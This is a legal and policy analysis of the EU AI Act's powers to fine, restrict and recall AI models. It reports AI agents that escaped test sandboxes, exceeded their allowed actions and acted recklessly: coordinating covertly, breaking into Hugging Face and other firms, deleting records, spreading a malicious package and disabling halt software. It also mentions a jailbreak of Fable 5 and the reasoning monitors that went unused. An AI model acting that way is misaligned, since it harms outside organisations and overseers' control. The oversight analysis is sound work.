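The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for any breach by a model provider as 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 makes no such distinction.) The 3% figure is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds €500 million.

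| Provider | Turnover in preceding year | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model developer | €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million |
| Mid-sized developer | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | More than €300 billion | More than €9 billion | More than €9 billion |

The small developer's maximum fine is €15 million, one and a half times its yearly turnover. If it sold a high-risk system instead of a model, the maximum would be €300,000, because Article 99 caps fines for small companies at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. Article 101 has no such rule. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission shouldn't impose anything near €15 million, but the difference between the two articles is hard to justify.

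Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion, which assumes that the whole group's revenue counts. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "provider", which could be one subsidiary, and a company facing a fine of this size would raise the point.

The ceiling on fines is based on the preceding year's turnover, which benefits a fast-growing laboratory. If its turnover doubles from €10 billion to €20 billion, the ceiling in the second year is still €300 million, or 1.5% of that year's turnover.

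In setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. It has five years to impose the fine. Requests for information, requests for access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one. The Court can uphold or annul a request for a recall, but can't rewrite it.

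### No daily penalties

A one-off fine does little to hurry a company that has already decided to pay it. Daily penalties would work better, but the Commission appears to have no power to impose them on a model provider. Article 101 mentions how to set the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation includes such payments in its time limits, but no provision authorises them, and a penalty needs a clear legal basis. The phrase in Article 101 is probably left over from drafting.

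Article 75c authorises daily penalty payments for AI systems built on a model from the same provider, so the Commission has stronger enforcement powers against a developer's chatbot than against the model it runs on.

| | General-purpose model | Same-provider system |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Request for measures | Binding decision |
| Inspection of premises | Not provided for | Yes, within the Union |
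| Urgent action | Interim measures, on a doubtful legal basis; request with a later hearing | Order with a later hearing |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Fine for breaking a commitment | Not mentioned | Expressly provided |
| Ceiling for a small company | The higher figure | The lower figure |

Legislators added the powers over AI systems in 2026 and left Articles 93 and 101 unchanged, so the AI Office has stronger powers over systems than over models. This is the wrong way round if the model is the source of the danger, because a faulty model affects every product built on it, not just the users of one chatbot. The AI Office can still use its powers over systems to get some models fixed. A developer that faces daily penalties over its own assistant may repair the underlying model for everyone because that is the cheapest way to repair the assistant. This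 won't work with a developer that sells only API access and has no product of its own.

### Who would do the testing

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan, and has many models to test. Not all of the Code of Practice's 21 signatories make models with systemic risk, but those that do release new versions every few months, and each version may need testing. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

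Outside experts can make up part of the shortage, but the AI Office's staff still have to choose them, define the tests, judge the results and defend those results in court against a developer that knows its model far better. If point (c) is read as requiring an evaluation for a recall, the number of evaluations that 36 people can manage also limits how many models the Commission can have recalled.

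### Would the Commission ever use it?

Christoph argues that the powers should be taken seriously, citing the Digital Services Act. That law's duties for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach once the Commission began asking questions and publishing findings. Model providers also deal with one enforcer instead of 27 national authorities, so they can't look for a lenient one.

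The power to recall a model can influence developers even if the Commission never uses it. A developer has good reason to offer a commitment early if it knows the Commission can read its internal tests, examine its weights and then remove its model from a market of some 450 million people. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that such a measure is practicable and can be temporary.

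One reason to doubt that the Commission would order a recall is the damage it would do to businesses that depend on a leading model, most of which will have done nothing wrong. The Commission would have to weigh that harm against a risk it may be unable to prove without months of testing. A developer that expects the Commission to hesitate can keep negotiating, and the AI Office's declared preference for dialogue gives it plenty of opportunity. The DSA precedent isn't wholly reassuring either, since its cases concerned content moderation and interface design, where a year's delay is tolerable.

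The sceptics' doubts are probably justified for a full recall of a leading model, at least as a first step, but not for a restriction. A request to switch off one dangerous function would harm far fewer customers, be easier to defend as proportionate and still carry the threat of a fine. It could work well against a fault that persists for weeks, such as the coding agents' disabling of their halt software. The provider's staff will have to act first against a danger that develops in hours, because no version of this procedure is that fast.

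The AI Office could shorten the procedure by asking each developer now, in its compliance dialogues, which functions the developer can switch off separately, how long that takes and which customers would need a warning. With the answers, officials could draft a precise request in a day. They would also know which developers can't restrict their models at all without shutting them down for everyone.

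## Carrying out a withdrawal: what can be switched off

When the Commission requests the recall of a general-purpose model, or a national authority orders the recall of a system built on one, the provider's options depend mostly on where the copies run. If they all run on its own servers, it can end their use within a few hours. If customers have their own copies, the provider needs their help. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't end the model's use.

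In the table, withdrawal again applies to new customers and recall applies to existing ones. The times are estimates, and only those for APIs and cloud companies have a good precedent.

| How the provider supplies the model | Withdrawal | Recall | Likely time | How to check | What stays in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Close sign-ups, remove the app from stores | Block existing accounts | Hours | Try to sign up and log in from the country concerned | Access by people who disguise their location |
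| API | Refuse new customers | Refuse all requests | Hours | Send test requests, demand server logs | Models that others trained on its answers |
| Resale through a cloud company | Have the cloud company stop offering it | Have the cloud company refuse all requests | Hours to a day | Test every region and reseller | Any reseller's service that nobody has told to stop |
| Copy on a customer's servers or devices | Stop deliveries and new licences | Disable it by update or licence key, or have the customer delete it | Days if connected, weeks or never if not | Licence records, written confirmations, inspections | Offline machines and backups |
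| Downloadable weights | Delete the download page | Ask users to delete their copies | Hours for the page; a recall never finishes | Search hosting sites | Every copy that somebody keeps |

### The provider's own app: ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

A chatbot app on a phone usually sends each question to the provider's servers, where the model runs. The provider can therefore disable every installed copy without access to the phones.

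On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data from people in Italy. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law, and OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy. The Garante acted under data protection law, which has no recall power, but because a chatbot processes whatever people type into it, OpenAI could comply quickly only by closing the service there.

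Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set out nine measures for OpenAI, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data, let people object or have errors corrected, and ask users in Italy their age. The Garante would suspend its blocking order on the day OpenAI completed the seven. ChatGPT reopened in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

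An authority that orders a recall under the AI Act should attach a similar list. The list would give the company a reason to act quickly, and customers could see roughly what has to happen before the service returns.

An official can easily check a block like this by trying to log in. Making the block complete is harder, because companies usually work out a user's country from the internet address, which a virtual private network can disguise.

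### APIs and cloud companies: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of security partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department restricted both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

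Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models entirely.

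An EU order would more likely divide customers by country, which companies can do fairly well, as OpenAI did in Italy. But if the Commission wanted to exempt hospitals, or to keep a model available only to vetted customers, it could run into the same problem as the US government.

The cut-off was fast, passing through three companies in about five hours. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The same day, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", as Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported. APIYI (2026), a reseller that obtained the model through AWS, posted its own notice at 10:25 p.m. Washington time.

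Article 93 applies only to the model's provider, so an EU recall would also depend on the provider's contracts with cloud companies. If a contract let a cloud company keep offering a model for thirty days after notice, the provider would have difficulty complying with a recall during that period. The Commission could ask about such clauses before it needs a recall.

Confirming that a model has been cut off in this channel takes more than one test request. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check model names, aliases and routing rules, because their software might still call a suspended model indirectly. Officials have the same problem, and a dishonest provider could keep a recalled model running under another name. The Commission could use its information powers to demand the server logs, which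 would be harder to fake than an error message.

Access returned more gradually. On 26 June the government let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was also working on AWS's model service that day.

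When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless coding requests more often than before and passed them to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance. A firm that had tested its product on Fable 5 in early June needed to test it again in July.

Even a complete API recall has no effect on imitations of the model that other developers may already have trained. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

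### Copies on a customer's own machines

Some customers run models on their own servers because they can't send confidential data outside, and some devices contain a small model so they work offline. A withdrawal is still simple, because the provider only has to stop delivering copies. A recall, however, depends on what the provider built in beforehand.

If the software has to renew its licence every day, the provider can stop the connected copies within 24 hours by refusing the next renewal. If the software never connects to the provider, the customer has to delete it. Suppose a company has supplied 400 copies, of which 340 renew daily, 45 connect once a month and 15 never connect. It could disable 85% within a day and about 96% within a month. For the last 15, it would have to telephone the customers, ask for written confirmation of deletion and perhaps send someone to check. Deleted copies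 can also return when an employee restores a backup.

A national authority can help if the copy is part of an AI system, because it can address its order to the deployer as well as the provider. The Commission can't address an order to the deployer under Article 93, so it has to rely on the provider to get its customers to delete their copies. The provider may have no contractual right to make them do so.

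Remote switches create a security risk, because an attacker who gains control of the licence server can disable every customer at once. A hospital or grid operator may therefore reasonably refuse to buy software that stops when it loses contact with its maker. For these customers, an agreed procedure for deleting the model by hand may be better, even though it is slower.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

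DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers both a chatbot and a model that anyone can download. The model and its code are free to use and modify, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. In 2025, Italy acted only against the chatbot.

The Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. They answered the next day that they had never entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law didn't apply to them and that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the Garante checked and found that the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. In the AI Act's terms, DeepSeek had partly withdrawn the chatbot but had not recalled it.

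On 30 January the Garante ordered the two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It warned of criminal penalties and fines, but addressed the order only to the companies, not to internet providers. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted to return to Italy and negotiated, whereas DeepSeek's companies denied that they operated there. The order also did not affect an Italian firm running a downloaded copy of the model on its own server, because DeepSeek received no data from that firm.

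The same limit would apply to the AI Act. A model's weights are a set of files that fit on an ordinary hard disk. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer has no account to block or licence to revoke, and usually doesn't know who has a copy. A built-in permission check wouldn't help, because it would have to be part of the software that runs the weights, and the user controls that software and can replace it.

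Deleting most of the copies achieves little either, since anyone can make more from a single remaining copy. People also compress models, retrain them and merge them with others, then publish the result under a new name. A hosting site that searches for the original files won't find these versions.

An authority can still reduce how widely people use such a model:

- **Hosting sites.** Most people download models from a few large sites. The developer can delete its own page there, and an authority can ask the site to remove other people's copies. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to have a procedure for reporting illegal content, though no court has decided whether the weights of a recalled model count as such.
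- **Commercial deployers.** A bank or recruitment agency has a known address, auditors and something to lose. If its AI system breaches the Act, the national authority can order it to stop, whether the model inside came from an API or a download.
- **Later versions.** The developer still controls what it publishes next. The Commission can require safeguards in the new version, and most commercial users will eventually move to it.

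These steps work best against careless use by respectable companies. They do very little about a criminal group with its own servers, even though such a group may be the reason for the recall. The time to stop a dangerous open model is before its developer publishes it, when the only copies are on the developer's machines. This makes the risk assessment before release much more important for open models than for models behind an API, where the developer can undo a mistaken release the same day.

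### How far an EU order reaches

A recall under the AI Act requires the provider to stop supplying customers in the EU, but the provider may continue everywhere else, as OpenAI did in 2023 when only Italy lost access to ChatGPT. The customer's location probably matters more than the server's, so a data centre in Stockholm could apparently keep serving a company in Brazil after the provider had withdrawn the model from the EU.

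For AI systems, Article 2 of the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. A Paris company therefore couldn't escape the recall of its CV-sorting program by having its New York office run it and send back the rankings.

Withdrawing a model from the EU can't stop harm that begins elsewhere. If an attacker outside the EU uses the model to break into a European power company, the withdrawal doesn't hinder the attacker. It may put the defenders at a disadvantage, because the power company's own security staff would lose access to the model.

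The American order reached further. AWS offered Fable 5 from Stockholm as well as Virginia, according to Channy (2026) on the AWS News Blog, so cutting off every region also cut off customers whose requests had never left Europe. The US government could do this because Anthropic is an American company. The EU has similar power over developers based in the Union, but the AI Act does not allow the Commission to order a worldwide recall even from them.

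It is uncertain whether US law allowed the order. Export controls apply to technology that leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, but Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the weights of a model behind an API never leave the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had previously not applied these controls to remote access to cloud software. The AI Act avoids this dispute because it treats API access as a way of placing a model on the market.

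### A hospital loses its model

The faster a provider cuts off a model, the less time the systems built on it have to stop safely. Suppose that in 2028 a hospital uses a triage tool, a high-risk system under Annex III, to suggest how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. A small firm built the tool on a large developer's model, which it accesses through a cloud company. The Commission learns that criminals are using the model to attack computer networks and requests an immediate recall. The model stops responding at 11:21 on a Friday night, the Central European time at which the American letter arrived.

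Ten patients arrive each hour. With the tool, a nurse can assess each one in four minutes, which takes 40 minutes of every hour. Without it, each assessment takes ten minutes, so the nurse can assess only six patients an hour and the queue grows by four. If a second nurse arrives after five hours, 20 people are waiting unassessed, and one of them could be having a stroke. Together the two nurses can assess 12 patients an hour, only two more than arrive, so clearing the queue takes another ten hours.

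If the hospital had called in the second nurse within half an hour, the queue would have reached two and disappeared an hour later. The outcome depends far more on how quickly the hospital reacts than on the tool.

The developer has done what the Commission requested, but nobody has pressed the tool's stop function. The safe state that Article 14 requires applies to that function, and the tool cannot distinguish a recall from any other outage. Its response therefore depends on how the firm programmed it to handle errors. A badly designed tool gives every new patient the lowest priority, while a well-designed one shows clearly that it has no score, alerts the ward manager and prints a form for assessing patients by hand.

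People who rely on a model may not hear about its recall in time. Spencer Fane points out that in June 2026 the government imposed and lifted the controls without notifying the businesses that depended on the models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a monitoring page that copied AWS's status notice, labelled the cut-off "minor". A hospital whose computers alert staff only to major outages might have received no alert.

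The contract may not help much either. According to Spencer Fane, an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages for which suppliers usually give a refund and the long ones that let a customer cancel. Mayer Brown reports that one customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the American directive set aside. To challenge an Article 93 request, a European customer would first have to show that the request concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult for one customer among thousands.

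### A phased end date, a fallback model or an exemption

The Commission could give all customers more time, expect them to have a replacement ready, or let critical users keep the model. Article 93 mentions none of these options, but the power to restrict a model is broad enough to allow a later deadline or an exemption for critical users, and proportionality may require one of them.

| | Phased end date | Fallback model | Exemption for critical users |
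|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital does | Prepares while the old model still works | Switches to a second model or to manual assessment | Keeps using the old model |
| What somebody has to prepare | A timetable | A tested replacement and trained staff | A list of critical users and their accounts |
| Main danger | Everyone keeps access to a dangerous model | The replacement ranks patients differently | The hospital keeps a faulty model, or others misuse its access |
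| Works best when | The danger grows slowly | The staff have practised the switch | The danger comes from other users |

The choice between them depends on where the danger comes from. An exemption for the hospital's triage tool makes sense if criminals are misusing the model, because the tool is harmless. But if the model has begun to give wrong medical answers, the hospital especially should not keep it. A recall order should therefore state the reason clearly enough for customers to tell which case applies, even if officials have to withhold technical details.

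Providers already phase out models in ordinary circumstances. AWS promises on its *Claude Fable 5* page not to retire the model before 9 June 2027 and to allow a final period of at least six months for moving to another model. An emergency recall can't offer anything close to that, but one hour's warning would have let the hospital in the example put a second nurse at the desk before the model stopped responding. An extra hour would rarely give attackers much that they didn't already have.

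An exemption can be hard to arrange. In its letter of 26 June 2026, the US government freed the organisations listed in an annex from the licence requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Most of them run or defend critical infrastructure, but they had already been without the model for two weeks. The exemption also covered only Mythos 5, so it did not help businesses that had built products on Fable 5. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior official later told Congress that no other departments had reviewed the original order. Such a review might have produced the list of exempt organisations before the cut-off.

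The model's developer also can't exempt individual hospitals from a withdrawal if it sees only the account of the firm that made the triage tool. That firm may use the same account to serve thirty hospitals and other businesses, such as hairdressers. It could easily solve this by keeping its critical customers on a separate account and telling the developer which one it is. It would be sensible to record this in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between them.

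A fallback model takes the most work. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises developers to write their software so that they can change the model in a setting, without rebuilding the product. For a high-risk system, the firm also has to check that the second model doesn't, for example, underestimate chest pain in women. Greenberg Traurig reminds companies to review their data rules, customer contracts and any sector-specific law before switching.

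The firm should include the second model in the original conformity assessment, before it sells the tool. Under Article 3(23), a change can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, only if the provider did not plan for it in the original one. If the firm planned for the second model, it can switch to it at short notice. Otherwise it may have to choose between an unassessed model and none. The second model should come from a different developer, since two models from the same company may share a fault or fall under the same order.

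Hospitals and other critical users should therefore have a fallback, including staff who can work without any model, and authorities should give an hour's or a day's warning whenever the danger allows it. Exemptions are best kept for the few users who can't manage without one. An exemption also binds only the authority that grants it, so the Commission can't exempt a European hospital from an order issued in Washington.

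## The 2026 AI agent break-outs as a test of these powers

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The Commission has since questioned both companies, and its spokesman has mentioned the power to recall a model. But the break-ins happened before that power applied, in tests that the AI Act may not cover.

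### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models can find and exploit security flaws, which helps it decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In such a test, an agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and attacks a practice target. OpenAI switches off some of the usual safeguards to see what the model itself can do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe what happened. In May, agents that should have worked separately began leaving one another messages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed this around the same time. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to a test that was still running, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI tightened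 its controls and resumed security tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alarm. It found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

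Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. It already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

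A model that OpenAI had built for internal research and didn't intend to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, without the safeguards in customers' versions.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July, and the company reported a fourth incident on 9 September. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet.

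- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations in January, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
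- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic. The company halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its search, but the runs it was looking for had already ended. Two of the affected organisations it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything.

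The model that stopped by itself carried on attacking in most cases when researchers reran it from various points in the same test. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, from its own testing. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

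### How the EU responded

The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler. More than 30 providers received one. The requests were probably more a general check than an investigation of the break-outs, because they went mainly to companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office, as Cornelißen notes. As of September, the Commission hadn't said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

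The Commission's tone sharpened after further disclosures about OpenAI's agents. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that the agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, to exchange messages. The Commission said two days later that it had received an incident report about this, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, later declined to say when the report had arrived. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He announced no plan to use these powers.

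The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. In a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel that the requests asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. In Dublin the same day, Virkkunen said that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control".

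On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) covered the report on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

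A request for information doesn't establish that a company broke the AI Act. The Commission hasn't concluded that either company did, and it hadn't announced formal proceedings by 6 December. Opening proceedings wouldn't establish a breach either, because the Commission would still have to show that the Act applied to what the companies were doing.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

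Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives his comments at greater length.

Article 2(8) supports him because it exempts research and testing done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Recital 25, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the exemption includes product-oriented research, so a company doesn't lose it by testing a model it hopes to sell. The European Commission's FAQ also says that the Act does not apply to research and development before release.

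Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting in the real world, but OpenAI intended them to stay in a sandbox, so the break-in does not seem to fit this definition.

Scannell's argument works less well for a model that is already on sale. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the Union in July, its tests of that model weren't exempt. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version, but that version differed mainly in lacking safeguards, which are largely separate software around the model.

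### The Commission's argument from effects

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This is a sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the Act. For models, the Act applies under Article 2(1) only if somebody places the model on the market. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, that means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The break-out did not amount to OpenAI supplying its research model to Hugging Face.

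The official's reference to an impact on the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition helps determine what a provider must do about a model the Act already covers, but it doesn't extend the Act to other models.

For AI systems, the Commission could instead rely on the rule about output used in the Union, arguing that the agents' commands were output and that servers in Europe executed them. However, recital 22 describes this rule as covering output *intended* for use in the Union, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to send anything to Hugging Face.

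### Can the Act cover a model that nobody outside the company uses?

Andrš starts from OpenAI's research model and argues that the Act may cover unreleased models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research, makes the most detailed case for this view and also sets out the counterarguments.

Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service if it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". An AI developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent could therefore be putting that agent into service. Recital 97 then treats the model inside the agent as placed on the market, even though no customer can buy it. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

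Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research more leniently than product development but requires researchers to work under controlled conditions and with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would qualify, but a large model that helps a company develop its next product probably wouldn't.

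OpenAI's research model falls between the two. OpenAI says that only a few of its staff used the model, and only for internal research. But the company trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, abilities that are useful in commercial products. If OpenAI used what it learned to improve those products, it would be hard to claim that science was the sole purpose.

Even without the exemption in Article 2(6), the model would come under the Act only if the Commission could show that OpenAI had put an agent built on it into service in the Union. OpenAI doesn't say in its account where the staff who used the model work. Pistillo favours covering internal use but considers testing *before* internal use to be outside the Act. The argument for coverage is therefore stronger for an agent that writes a company's code every day than for one the company is still evaluating.

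| Model | Scientific research, Article 2(6) | Testing before release, Article 2(8) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Possibly exempt, depending on how OpenAI used it | Exempt, unless OpenAI had already put it into service in the Union | Probably outside the Act |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not exempt, because OpenAI sells it | Not exempt if it was already on the EU market | Covered if already on the EU market |
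| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Not exempt, because Anthropic developed them as products | Exempt for tests before release | Tests probably outside; duties apply from release |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Possibly exempt | Exempt, unless Anthropic had already put it into service in the Union | Probably outside the Act |

The Commission's most promising argument concerns the models that the companies sell. Article 55 and the Code of Practice require providers to assess the systemic risks of such models throughout their life, including during development. The Commission could ask whether Anthropic knew enough about Mythos 5 when it released the model in June. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave it no warning of misconduct this serious. Bloomberg's sources mention a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal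 research.

The duty to report incidents raises the same question of scope. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. This is plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and the duty might not have applied if the internal research model had acted alone. The Next Web also points out this gap in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

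Both companies would also argue that the Commission can fine them only for failures that continued after 2 August. The Commission couldn't yet fine model providers in July, and EU law restricts retroactive penalties.

Even if Scannell is right, Article 2(8) requires companies to follow other EU law, such as data protection law, when they run tests. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

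### Who could have halted OpenAI's agents?

The table takes the stages of the Hugging Face incident in order. It assumes, in the Commission's favour, that the Act covered the tests.

| Stage | Who could have halted the agents | Provision | In force then? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, May to 7 July | OpenAI's staff | Article 55, duty to mitigate systemic risk | Yes, but the Commission couldn't enforce it | Yes, they had an alarm two weeks before the breach |
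| Test, May to 7 July | A human overseer with a stop function | Article 14(4)(e) | No, and it will cover only high-risk systems | Yes, if the overseer had understood the danger |
| Escape, 8 to 10 July | OpenAI's staff | Article 55 | Yes, but the Commission couldn't enforce it | Yes, but they didn't notice the new escape |
| Escape, 8 to 10 July | The Commission | Articles 75a and 93 | No | No, it had three days and presumably no information |
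| Breach, 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's staff | Article 55 | Yes, but the Commission couldn't enforce it | They could have limited it, but didn't know about it |
| Breach, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by blocking access | None needed | Not applicable | Only partly, since the agents had already copied data |
| Disclosure, 16 to 21 July | OpenAI's staff | Article 55 | Yes, but the Commission couldn't enforce it | Too late for Hugging Face |
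| After disclosure | The Commission | Articles 75a and 93 | From 2 August | No, OpenAI had already shut the models down |

OpenAI's staff had the technical means to end the tests at every stage and needed no legal power to do so. On 27 June they investigated the alarm, traced it to the right test and let that test continue. Knight Capital's technicians made a comparable mistake in 2012, when they tried to repair a faulty trading system without disconnecting it. In both cases, a stop button would have helped only if somebody had been willing to press it.

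OpenAI has since changed its rules. For the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. If it had applied the 30-minute rule on 27 June and classed that alarm as one of the most severe, its staff would probably have paused the test two weeks before the breach.

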